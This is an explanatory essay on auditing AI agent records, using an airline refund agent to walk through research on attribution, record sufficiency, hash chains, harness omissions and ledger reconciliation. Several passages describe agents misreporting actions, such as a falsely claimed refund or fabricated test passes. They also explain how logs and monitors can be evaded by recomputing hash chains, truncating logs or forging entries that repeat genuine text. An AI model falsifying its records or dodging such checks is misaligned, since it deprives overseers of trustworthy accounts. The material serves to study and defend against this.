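The airline can test whether its records let a reviewer find causes:

1. Pick actions at random from the run records, such as 60 refunds, cancellations and approvals. Include successful runs, because an agent can pay the right amount for the wrong reason.
2. Establish the causes by re-running each decision with parts of its input removed, next to a placebo with nothing removed. Some test runs can also contain a planted cause, such as an outdated rule, but the tester still has to confirm that it changed the action.
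3. Give the records to a reviewer who knows neither the planted causes nor the results of the re-runs. For each action, the reviewer names the message, document, instruction or component that caused it, or answers "cannot tell".
4. Compare the reviewer's answers with the established causes.

Suppose the reviewer is right about 42 of the 60 actions, wrong about eight and can't tell for ten. The score is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 80%. If a rule that always names the last thing the agent read is right 27 times (45%), reading the records added 25 percentage points. The tester should report wrong answers separately from "cannot tell", because a wrong answer leads engineers to fix the wrong thing, while "cannot tell" shows that the record is missing information.

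The re-runs have to use the same model version, and they have to use simulated services so that no real customer gets paid again. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the tester can't re-run the decision and has to rely on causes established earlier. A small number of runs can also mislead. With ten runs of each version, a fall from nine $310 refunds to four could still be due to chance, while a fall from nine to one almost certainly isn't.

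The reviewer's score applies only to actions that appear in the records, since an action that the harness never recorded can't enter the sample.

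## Scoring whether a record is sufficient for an audit

A reviewer can trace a refund to its cause and still not know whether anybody approved it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and work back to what the run record must contain. The verdict has five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether the action complied with a stated policy, r is the responsible party or chain of responsible parties, and σ is whatever protects the record from later changes. If any of these is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

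Nian and colleagues argue that a record can fail on any one of the five parts while satisfying the other four, so none is redundant. They consider adding timeliness or privacy as a sixth part, but treat timeliness as an aspect of compliance and privacy as a limit on what to record. They acknowledge having no formal proof that five parts are enough.

### The measures

| Part of the verdict | Measure | Calculation |
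|---|---|---|
| Action | Action coverage | Policy-relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all policy-relevant actions |
| Action | Record fidelity | Average share of the required fields that the record keeps, over the recorded actions |
| Context | Lifecycle coverage | Phases visible in the record ÷ phases that occurred |
| Compliance | Policy decidability | Rules that the record can settle ÷ all rules |
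| Responsibility | Attribution completeness | Policy-relevant actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them ÷ all policy-relevant actions |
| Integrity | Integrity level | 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained, 3 for signed |

The required fields are the minimum needed to reconstruct an action's outward effect. A phase is an unbroken stretch of steps of the same kind, such as waiting for an approval. It counts toward lifecycle coverage only if the record shows that it happened and what kind it was. A record with 90% lifecycle coverage might be missing one step or a thousand, so the tester also reports the gap burden, which is the total number of steps (or total time) in the missing phases.

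Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if every measure reaches a threshold set for that deployment and the gap burden stays below its own limit. A high score on one measure can't make up for a low score on another. They give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so an airline can't yet use the definition to decide whether its records are good enough.

### A worked example

Suppose a family of four cancels a trip and is owed $240 per person. The airline requires a supervisor to approve any refund above $200. The agent tries to pay the first refund, the harness blocks it, a supervisor approves all four, and the agent pays them.

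The run contains 20 policy-relevant actions. Each has five required fields: the tool, its arguments, the result, the time and the person who made the request.

| Actions | Number | Fields in the record |
|---|---|---|
| One identity check, three booking lookups, four cancellations, four refunds | 12 | All five |
| Searches of the fare rules | 6 | Three (no arguments or results) |
| The blocked refund and the supervisor's approval | 2 | None |

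action coverage = 18/20 = 0.90

record fidelity = (12 × 1 + 6 × 0.6)/18 ≈ 0.87

Fidelity leaves out the two unrecorded actions, so it can rise when the record gets worse. If the harness stopped recording the fare searches, fidelity would rise to 1 while coverage fell to 0.60. Multiplying the original fidelity and coverage scores gives 0.78, the share of the 100 required fields that the record contains.

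The airline has four rules for refunds:

| Rule | Can the record settle it? |
|---|---|
| The identity check comes before any change to a booking | Yes |
| Refunds go to the original card | Yes |
| No refund exceeds the price paid | Yes |
| A supervisor approves every refund above $200 | No, because the record has no approval field |

policy decidability = 3/4 = 0.75

The agent complied with the fourth rule, but an auditor can't establish that from the record.

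The run had seven phases: identity check, lookups, quote, blocked attempt, approval, payment and confirmation. Five are visible, so lifecycle coverage is 0.71. The supervisor also belongs in the chain of responsibility for the four refunds, so only 14 of the 20 actions have a complete chain, and attribution completeness is 0.70.

The missing approval lowers four scores. Recording it would raise action coverage to 0.95, lifecycle coverage to 0.86, attribution completeness to 0.95 and policy decidability to 1. Averaging the scores would therefore count the same gap four times.

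Policy decidability also depends on how the airline writes its list of rules. Adding a fifth rule that requires refunds to match the fare rules would lower the score to 0.60, because the record doesn't show what the searches returned. Adding six rules that are easy to decide from the record to the original four would raise the score to 0.90, even though the record hadn't changed. A tester should therefore list the undecidable rules along with the score.

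### Who supplies the count of 20?

Nian and colleagues leave it to each deployment to specify which actions are policy-relevant, and their formulas assume the true number of these actions is known. If the airline counts the actions in its own run record, it will find 18 out of 18 and report perfect coverage, so it has to get the total from a source other than that record.

In a test, the simulated airline can count every call it receives, but in real use the airline needs another party's records to check for missing actions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments while the agent's log has three. But an outside service can count only what reaches it. The airline's payment service would confirm the four refunds but miss both actions absent from the record, because the harness blocked one and the other took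 place among staff.

Phases have the same problem. If a record shows no approval phase, either nobody gave an approval or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that the harness may need to mark the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open.

Missing actions can also undermine a finding of compliance. An auditor can determine whether the first three rules were followed here only because neither missing action was a completed refund or a booking change. An auditor who knew only that two actions were missing could still find a violation among the visible refunds, but couldn't confirm that every refund went to the right card.

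### How one missing field makes many rules undecidable

The approval rule illustrates a general result that Nian and colleagues prove. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires and S the steps that could supply evidence for it. If some field in F is not recorded for any step in S, the rule is undecidable. The proof takes two steps:

1. To decide the rule, the auditor needs every field in F to appear somewhere in the records of the steps in S.
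2. One field appears in none of them, so the auditor can't decide the rule.

Nian and colleagues say this isn't a deep result, but it matters in practice. Without an approval field, the airline can't check whether its approval rules for refunds, upgrades or compensation were followed, however many runs it records. It also can't recover the field afterwards if nothing else in the surviving records reveals it.

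A record can include the field an auditor needs and still not let the auditor determine whether a rule was followed. For example, the approval field might be filled in for three refunds and blank for the fourth.

The result also depends on what "requires" means. If every refund had been $150, the airline would have complied with the approval rule whether or not its records had an approval field. An older method, from Garg, Jia and Datta's *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011), handles this better by treating each fact as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest as a smaller policy to check later. Nothing would remain to check for the $150 refunds, but for the family's refunds the algorithm would return the question of whether a supervisor approved these four payments. That is more useful to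 an auditor than "undecidable" because it identifies the missing evidence, and the check can continue once the airline finds it.

Garg and colleagues also distinguish facts that a program can look up from those that need human judgement. They applied the method to the 84 clauses on sending health information in HIPAA, a US privacy law, and estimated that a program could settle every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Some of the rest depend on matters such as whether a hospital believed a death was suspicious.

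The decidability score covers only rules that a program can check. It would not normally cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, so an airline with a score of 1 may still have records that are insufficient to determine whether some important rules were followed.

### The evidence in *Auditable Agents*

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three studies. The first looks for weaknesses before an agent is used, the second records actions as the agent runs, and the third tries to recover information after the records are gone.

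Nian and colleagues looked for weaknesses in six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, using Agent Audit, a program that scans an agent's code without running it. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues reason that projects with such basic security gaps are unlikely to meet the stricter requirements of an audit.

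This is indirect evidence at best, because the scanner looks for unsafe inputs, exposed passwords and excessive permissions, none of which shows whether a project records approvals. An agent could have an excellent record or none at all, however many of these flaws it has.

The 617 findings are also unconfirmed warnings. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) report in *Agent Audit* that the scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws in their own benchmark, with six false alarms. It did much worse in a comparison in *AgentLens* by Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), who have a competing tool. They could confirm none of its findings in the Langflow project and only three in Aider. One false alarm came from dummy keys in test files. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an AI assistant, an automatic filter dismissed 615 of 680 warnings as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by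 design.

Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record of the call and the decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. For the 20 actions in the family's refund, the median delay adds up to about a sixth of a second, while a single model response typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds.

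Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an airline handling 400 requests a day, with 20 calls each, would have almost 100 harmless calls stopped daily. Reviewing them would be a far greater burden than the milliseconds of delay Aegis adds. Aegis records who made a call more reliably than it records who delegated the work, so it only partly supports attribution.

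To study missing records, the researchers used a method that Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Only the Final Text Survives*. Each agent in a group has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys can work out which agent wrote which part of a text, even without names or logs. The method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent in groups of four to six agents.

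The researchers also removed the agents' names from records of failed runs and asked a model to identify the agent responsible. The model succeeded in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the method and in at most 4.2% without it. When the names were left in, the success rate was between 33% and 54%, so the method only partly makes up for the missing names.

This works only if every agent cooperates in advance, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. It also identifies only the author of a text, not the actions behind it. An auditor could learn which agent wrote "your refund has been approved", but not whether a supervisor had approved the refund.

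Nian and colleagues state that all three tools are their own and that they have not fully audited a deployed system. They also don't report coverage, fidelity or decidability scores for any real agent. The studies show that recording before execution can be fast and that some information about authorship can survive the loss of a log. They don't show how auditable today's agents are, or whether auditors who use the five measures reach better verdicts.

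### Is observability enough, and does auditing cost too much?

A tracing dashboard can omit approvals and allow later edits, so companies that already use tracing tools may wrongly assume they have what an auditor needs. To counter this assumption, Nian and colleagues cite a survey of 17 observability tools, which acknowledges that links between steps may be missing.

The objection is partly right, because the airline can fix its approval problem without a separate system by adding a field to its existing traces for who approved what, when and up to what amount. But its engineers had no reason to add that field while they used the traces only to find bugs. Somebody has to work out from the rules which fields the traces need.

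The harness correctly blocked the family's first refund but kept no record of doing so. If the agent often tries to pay refunds without approval, the airline won't be able to tell from its records. This matters even if, as others argue, blocking harmful actions is more important than auditing them.

Nian and colleagues address overhead by citing the 8.3-millisecond timing and suggesting selective recording, redaction of sensitive details and storage of short summaries. The timing doesn't include storage, staff or the work of connecting every tool. Privacy is harder, because a record detailed enough for an audit may conflict with laws that limit how much personal data a company can keep. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it.

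The list of required fields helps with both problems. An airline that knows its rules can keep the approval, the amount and the card used, and leave out parts of the conversation that no rule depends on. It has to choose carefully, though, because it can't go back and record a field it later needs.

### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish a card answering six questions about any agent system, and they give a partial card for Aegis as an example. The last column gives answers for the airline's record, assuming staff can edit the database that holds it.

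| Question | Aegis | The airline's record |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy-relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls with arguments, output, time and decision | 18 of 20; fare searches lack arguments and results |
| Which phases does the record cover? | Allowed, blocked, held and approved calls; no delegation | Five of seven; blocked attempts and approvals are missing |
| Which policies can a program check? | Configurable rules, with each decision stored | Three of four; not the approval rule |
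| What chain of responsibility is available? | The immediate caller and session; earlier links only in part | The agent and the customer, but not the supervisor |
| What protects the record from changes? | Level 3, signed and hash-chained | Level 0 |
| What happens if logs are missing or detached? | No built-in recovery | The payment service can confirm refunds, but not approvals |

A developer can fill in the card without testing anything, and a buyer can't tell from the entry "configurable rules" whether their own rules are decidable. The card is more useful when it gives counts, as in the airline's column, because an outsider can try to reproduce them.

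### Testing a judgement of sufficiency

A company could also answer all six questions by pointing to a log and assuming that it is sufficient. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this the container fallacy. The same record can be sufficient for one question and useless for a closely related one. For example, a log of permitted tool calls shows that the agent was allowed to request a refund, but not that the payment service paid it.

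*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measures how often simple checks make this mistake. It has 64 artificial cases, made from eight kinds of record. Each kind appears once intact and seven times damaged, for example with the policy removed, the delegation removed or the identities in conflict. A record is sufficient if it establishes everything needed about one decision, such as who acted, with what authority and under which policy. By design, only the eight intact records are sufficient.

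| Check | Cases called sufficient | Wrongly called sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 |
| A record in a valid format exists | 56 | 48 |
| A ledger or similar protected entry exists | 40 | 32 |
| Four standard kinds of document all exist | 8 | 0 |
| The record passes the validator for its own kind | 8 | 0 |
| Solozobov's own check of each property | 8 | 0 |

Checking only that a trace exists was wrong in 75% of cases, and checking for a ledger was wrong in 50%. A ledger can remain after the policy or delegation behind a decision is gone, so an auditor can't tell from the ledger's presence whether either still exists.

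These percentages don't estimate how often companies make the mistake. Seven eighths of the cases are insufficient by design, so a check that always returned "sufficient" would be wrong in 87.5% of them. Solozobov also deliberately made the weakest checks simple, and used a set of rules, not human auditors, to determine the correct answers.

Solozobov's check never wrongly called a record sufficient, but it classified only 56% of the individual properties correctly. It was right in 25% of cases about what the agent had requested, what it had been allowed to do and what it had done. It would therefore be unreliable for identifying what is missing from a record. The ordinary validators did just as well on the overall verdict.

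The validators might do worse on the airline's record. In *DEMM-Bench*, every intact record is sufficient, so a check that detects damage gets the right answer. The airline's record is intact and has every field its format calls for, so a validator would pass it even though the format has no approval field.

The airline can test its own checks by removing fields from a record. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) does this with published results of agent tests, along with 11 planted faults and eight harmless changes. For the refund agent, the tester starts with a record from the simulated airline that includes the approval and has enough information to decide all four rules. The tester then deletes one field at a time, each from a fresh copy. When the approval field is missing, the check should report the approval rule as undecidable and leave the other three verdicts unchanged. If it still reports that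 the agent complied, it isn't using the approval field. The test also needs the harmless changes, because otherwise a check that reports every rule as undecidable would pass.

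## Testing whether a record is complete and true

A run record can have every field that the airline's rules require and still be wrong. Somebody may have edited an entry, which is a failure of integrity, or the harness may never have written it, which is a failure of completeness. The harness may also have recorded something that didn't happen. Companies often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes, but those logs protect only integrity.

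### What each safeguard proves

| Safeguard | How it works | What it proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only log | The storage accepts new entries and refuses changes and deletions | Ordinary users haven't altered old entries | An administrator can switch the restriction off |
| Hash chain | Each entry carries a short value computed from its content and the previous entry's value | The entries still fit together | Somebody recomputes the whole chain or cuts off its end |
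| Signature | The holder of a secret key signs the latest value | The keyholder vouched for exactly these entries | The keyholder signs something false |
| Checkpoint held by another party | An outsider keeps the latest value and the number of entries | Nobody has since changed or removed the entries it covers | Later entries have no protection yet |

The integrity levels of Nian and colleagues rank the first three safeguards but have no separate level for a checkpoint.

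The short value in a hash chain is called a hash. In the design in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), a program applies SHA-256, a standard hash function, to each entry together with the previous hash:

hash of entry i = H(hash of entry i − 1, content of entry i)

The chain begins from a fixed value. To verify the log, a program repeats the calculation and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

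Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this four-entry log uses a toy version. It starts from 11, and for each entry it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund in dollars and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240 | 7 × 11 + 240 = 317 | 17 |
| 2 | $150 | 7 × 17 + 150 = 269 | 69 |
| 3 | $310 | 7 × 69 + 310 = 793 | 93 |
| 4 | $90 | 7 × 93 + 90 = 741 | 41 |

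Suppose somebody later changes the second refund to $180. The calculation now gives 99, but the log has 69, so the verifier reports entry 2. Replacing the 69 with 99 only moves the mismatch to entry 3, which would now need the hash 03. An editor who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash and produce a consistent log that ends in 11. Only someone who kept the old final hash, 41, can tell the difference. (The toy version would miss a change of exactly $100. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 hash.)

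Deleting entry 4 leaves three entries that still verify and end with the hash 93. *BioFirewall* (2026) stores the number of entries as well as the final hash, because otherwise a log with its last entries deleted looks like a complete but shorter log.

Suppose the agent also paid a $200 refund between the second and third entries, but the harness didn't record it. The log has the same four entries and still ends in 41. The signature is valid and the outsider's checkpoint matches, because every hash depends only on what the harness wrote. Likewise, if the harness wrote $150 when the customer received $180, the chain preserves the wrong amount. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a chained log for AI-assisted work, lists honest recording among its assumptions.

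A signature doesn't prove that a record is true if the software under suspicion holds the signing key. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) points out that an operator could swap in a cheaper model or disable a safety filter and still have a correctly signed record. Keeping the key from the model helps expose made-up tool calls. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call, so a model that reports a refund it never issued has no valid receipt for it. That software could still sign a false receipt.

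### Losing entries without tampering

A crash can remove entries from a record too. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. The service saves each decision to a hash chain before it answers, and it gives no decision that it can't save. In most of the 70 test runs, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off the service or something it depended on. The clients sent 155,946 requests and kept their own notes of the answers. Every decision they received was in the chain.

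Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed each save before writing it to disk. In five runs with a crash, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified, because the lost entries were the newest. At the airline, a customer could have a refund that no longer appears in the log.

Saving a decision before sending it can also leave a record of an approval for an action the agent never took. The chains in the main test included 287 decisions that never reached the client. Another 4,548 arrived after the two-second limit, by which time the client software would have given up and, under the strict setting, refused the call. An auditor therefore can't treat a recorded approval as proof that the agent made the refund.

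On Shaw's laptop, the service could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer organisation. The airline's 400 daily requests, at 20 calls each, come to about one call every 11 seconds, so speed isn't a problem. The main drawback is that refunds stop whenever the database is down. The service's default setting avoids this by letting calls run without a decision, so the airline would have to choose the strict setting. Shaw didn't test power failures or deletions by a dishonest administrator.

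### What harnesses leave out

Shaw's service recorded its own decisions accurately. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether outsiders can check records when only the harness writes them and might get them wrong.

The first part of an audit covered 16 agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenHands, Codex and SWE-agent. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept an append-only log, but that same software wrote it, and in one case also calculated a checksum for it. The other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model made these judgements and had to cite the file and line for each. A second company's model also found no framework that qualified. People didn't check this part of the audit, and it doesn't cover closed-source products such as Claude Code.

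The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it recorded the model as saying that every test had passed, which the model had never said. The hash chain verified on all 28 records.

Even without any interference, SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and 37 of the model's 412 calls (9%) were missing. SWE-agent accepts only one call at a time. When the model sends several together, or adds an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again without saving the reply or the rejection.

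SWE-agent rejected at least 35 of the 37 missing calls, so those calls had no effect. But an auditor may still need to know that the agent tried to make them, as with the family's blocked refund.

How often the records were misleading also depended on the model. Dai and colleagues found gaps or errors that would mislead a reader in 4 of 28 SWE-agent records with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. Across all five harnesses they ran, 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. A harness that produces complete records with one model may leave gaps after a model update, so the tester should repeat the check whenever the model changes.

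### Whether a careful reader can tell

Dai and colleagues gave three models the records of 140 runs on 14 coding tasks, along with the original failing test and the final code changes. The models could usually identify the software fault the agent had been working on. Claude Sonnet 5 named it in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. No model named it in more than 17% of runs when given only the final code.

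Readers were much worse at noticing false records. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. Readers saw one record at a time, without knowing whether it was the original or the copy.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
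| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Which model is the best reader depends on how much harm false alarms do, although Dai and colleagues treat Claude as the best. For both Claude and Gemini, the share of altered records caught exceeds the share of clean records wrongly flagged by 43.5 percentage points. Claude is the better choice when alterations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 records were altered, Claude would find about five of them and wrongly flag about 50 clean records, so fewer than one in ten of its flags would be right. Gemini would find eight or nine and wrongly flag more than 400.

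These figures apply to careful alterations. The researchers improved the altered copies until a Claude model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick the false one. This may have made the test harder for Claude than for the other readers. A DeepSeek model still picked the false version 61% of the time.

Missing entries were especially hard to notice. For the records that aider had falsified, the researchers asked two of the models directly whether each was a faithful account. Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both models were better at noticing the added statement. Claude caught it in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11, perhaps because the statement described a test run for which the record had no output.

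The models also overstated the strength of their evidence. Their output described 87% to 96% of the passages they cited as resting on more than the agent's own words. A fixed rule based on who had written each passage put the share at 41% to 69%. Human annotators agreed with the rule on 82 of 100 passages. An auditor who uses a model to read records shouldn't rely on the model's account of how well the evidence supports its findings.

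### Comparing the record with an independent one

Even a more careful reader would have only the harness's account, so Dai and colleagues kept an independent record that the harness could not write to. They collected it at two points the harness couldn't avoid. A program between the harness and the model logged every message, and the sandbox logged every process that started and every file that changed.

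Another program then compared the two records. Entries found only in the independent record were omissions from the run record, and entries found only in the run record were invented or altered.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the matching rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations: 29 of 30 removed entries, 16 of 17 changed ones and all 19 added ones. In the 84 clean records, it reported no invented or altered entries. It reported omissions in 15 of them, but these were calls that SWE-agent had really dropped.

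Even with no false alarms in 84 independent runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.5%, or 14 false alarms a day at 400 refund requests. The result also depends on good matching rules. In an earlier test on 115 clean records, the program flagged 37 using only the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand. Most of the flagged records contained a final tool result that the harness had saved but never sent to the model. Adding exceptions after reading the records cut the number to one, so the later test is better evidence because its rules were fixed. When the researchers applied the same rules to two more harnesses, the comparison found 52 of 56 alterations and again reported no invented or altered entries in the clean records.

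The researchers also had a model that knew the rules try to add false entries. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated genuine text got through, because the program checked only whether the text had occurred and not how often. They then tightened the rule on repeats, and all 50 attempts in the second round failed. The stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. An airline could apply the same kind of check by making sure that one payment doesn't account for two refund entries.

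The program between the harness and the model added about 1.2 milliseconds per call. The independent record needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the run records. The researchers' way of storing it used 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

### Events that neither record contains

*Hearsay* used only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, in a sandbox where the only way out was through the logging program. The researchers could log every process because they controlled the whole machine. An airline can't do that inside a payment company's systems, so the *Hearsay* result of 64 out of 66 doesn't predict how well a comparison of refund records would work.

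It also matters where in the system the airline records events. In one experiment, a harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the run record received it. The log of messages to the model therefore contained the same false result. The log of processes showed the original failure in all 11 runs where the harness made this change. If a harness falsely reports to the model that a refund went through, a log of the model's messages will match the run record. The airline needs the payment service's own ledger to find out that no money moved.

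Comparing computer records also won't reveal an event that is missing from all of them, such as a supervisor approving a refund by telephone. A second record helps little if it depends on the first. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that "a source should not be treated as independent merely because it is distinct." For example, a payments dashboard that imports its figures from the harness repeats the harness's mistakes.

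The operator may control both records. Dai and colleagues checked for this by retrieving the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the strictest test, and every copy matched. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so an auditor can't count on getting a copy of every call.

### A procedure for reconciling two records

1. List the policy-relevant actions and choose a point that each one has to pass. Refunds go through the payment service, booking changes through the reservation system and approvals through the system where supervisors sign in. A program between the harness and the model can also record calls that the harness refuses.
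2. Close the other routes and test that they are closed. The tester tries to pay a refund without going through the recording point, and tries to write to the independent record with the harness's credentials. Both attempts should fail.
3. Record each action at that point, with a shared identifier, the amount, the recipient and the result. Save the request before the action runs and the result afterwards, so that the record distinguishes a permitted refund from a completed one.
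4. Fix the matching rules and exceptions on trial runs, before looking at the records under examination. Each independent entry can match only one entry in the run record.
5. Compare the records in both directions, after pending payments have had time to finish.
6. Test the comparison on copies with removed, changed and added entries, and on clean copies. Comparing a run record with the independent record of a different run is another useful check. Dai and colleagues did this with 199 clean records, and the program flagged every one.
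7. Report every mismatch, including those that nobody can explain.

It is easy to record an agent's actions at the wrong point and miss some of them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a program watching only an agent's shell commands misses files that the agent reads or edits with its built-in tools. The researchers added the agent's own event stream and compared the files before and after each run. The event stream fills the gap, but it comes from the software under test, so only the file comparison is independent evidence.

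Suppose that one day's run records show 401 refunds and the payment service's ledger shows 403:

| Result of the comparison | Refunds |
|---|---|
| Same identifier, amount and card | 398 |
| Same identifier, different amount | 2 |
| Only in the payment ledger | 3 |
| Only in the run records | 1 |

There are six mismatches, although comparing the totals would suggest only two missing refunds. The run records include 400 of the 403 payments (99.3%), and two of those 400 have the wrong amount.

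A mismatch doesn't show who was at fault. In the mail gateway example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the agent may have sent the unlogged email by another route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The airline can rule out a person using the agent's account by giving the agent its own account with the payment service. The refund may appear only in the run records because the agent falsely claimed to have made it, or because the payment failed after the harness recorded it.

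When another company runs the service, the airline needs evidence from that company. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every call it receives, encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. An agent's operator couldn't forge these receipts without the service's key. But a service could collude with the operator, and actions that don't involve a participating service produce no receipt. Figuera also acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The airline's contract with its payment company could instead require a daily ledger.

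### What anchoring on a blockchain adds

A checkpoint held by an outsider is reliable only if the outsider is. If the airline and a passenger's lawyer don't trust the same company to hold it, they can use a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a system that does this. It chains the agent's recorded events and divides them into groups, of 100 by default. It then combines the hashes in each group in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree, links that final hash to the previous group's and publishes the result. The tree lets someone prove that an event belongs to a group without revealing the other events.

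The researchers edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event because there is no later entry to check it against. The chain and the tree together detected every change. Only the blockchain exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log, such as one an airline might show a regulator after giving the passenger a different one.

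Recording an event took about 48 microseconds. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The airline's 8,000 calls a day would cost about $551 on the main network or 18 cents on the cheaper one. A group of 100 calls would take about 18 minutes to fill, and until the system publishes the group's hash, an intruder could rewrite those events without contradicting anything on the blockchain. Smaller groups shorten that time but cost proportionally more.

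| Who holds the checkpoint | Whom a checker has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The airline | None |
| Anyone who received a signed summary | The holder of the signing key | Negligible |
| A public log run by a third party | The log's operator | Low |
| A timestamping authority | The authority | Low |
| A public blockchain | The blockchain's continued operation | Medium |

Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that a public log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where both sides have already agreed on an auditor. They didn't test those alternatives, so their results don't show how much more a blockchain would detect. The airline also has to keep the logged events, because without them the published hash proves only that a log once existed.

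The paper states that completeness is not a goal of the system. If the harness never recorded the $200 refund, the blockchain would permanently store the correct hash of an incomplete log. Comparing the log with the payment ledger would reveal the missing refund, so the airline should pay for that comparison first. It can then store hashes of both records on the blockchain, because someone able to edit both could otherwise make them agree.

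## Checking a stated claim about a deployed agent

Comparing a run record with a payment ledger can reveal that three refunds are missing from the record, but a buyer or regulator usually starts with a vague claim in a sales document, such as "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check that claim as written because it doesn't specify a period, define approval or identify any records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes how to rewrite such claims so that an auditor can check them.

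### What a claim has to specify

A claim is auditable if it specifies four things before the auditor reaches a verdict. The table shows all four for the paper's example about emails and a similar claim about the airline's refunds.

| Element | External emails | Large refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a signed-in person approves each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it | Refund policy, version 4: a supervisor approves each refund above $200 before the agent pays it |
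| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 | Refunds above $200 that the agent paid in November 2026 |
| Records and their writers | Agent log (the agent), approval log (the authorisation server), delivery log (the mail gateway) | Run record (the harness), approval log (the staff sign-in system), ledger (the payment company) |
| Decision rule | Each delivery needs an earlier approval for the same recipient and attachment | Each payment needs an earlier approval for the same booking, amount and card |

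An auditor can't check a claim as vague as "our agent is safe," or one that depends on records the auditor can't obtain. The claim also has to name who writes each record, because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

The airline should also choose its decision rule before seeing the records. Otherwise, it could decide to count approvals that supervisors gave the day after a payment.

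The email claim in the table is narrower than the original sentence. It leaves out emails without attachments, so it could still pass if the agent pasted a confidential document into the body of an email. Under P-7, one approval may also cover several documents for the same recipient. An operator who publishes the result should therefore publish the rewritten claim with it.

### The three verdicts

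For a claim that every action in scope complied with a policy, the auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one authenticated action in scope broke the policy.
- Supported: the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions complied.
- Undecidable: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing record.

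Nian and colleagues call a single rule "undecidable" when the record isn't enough to tell whether the agent followed it. Checking a claim about a whole month also requires evidence that no action is missing from the record.

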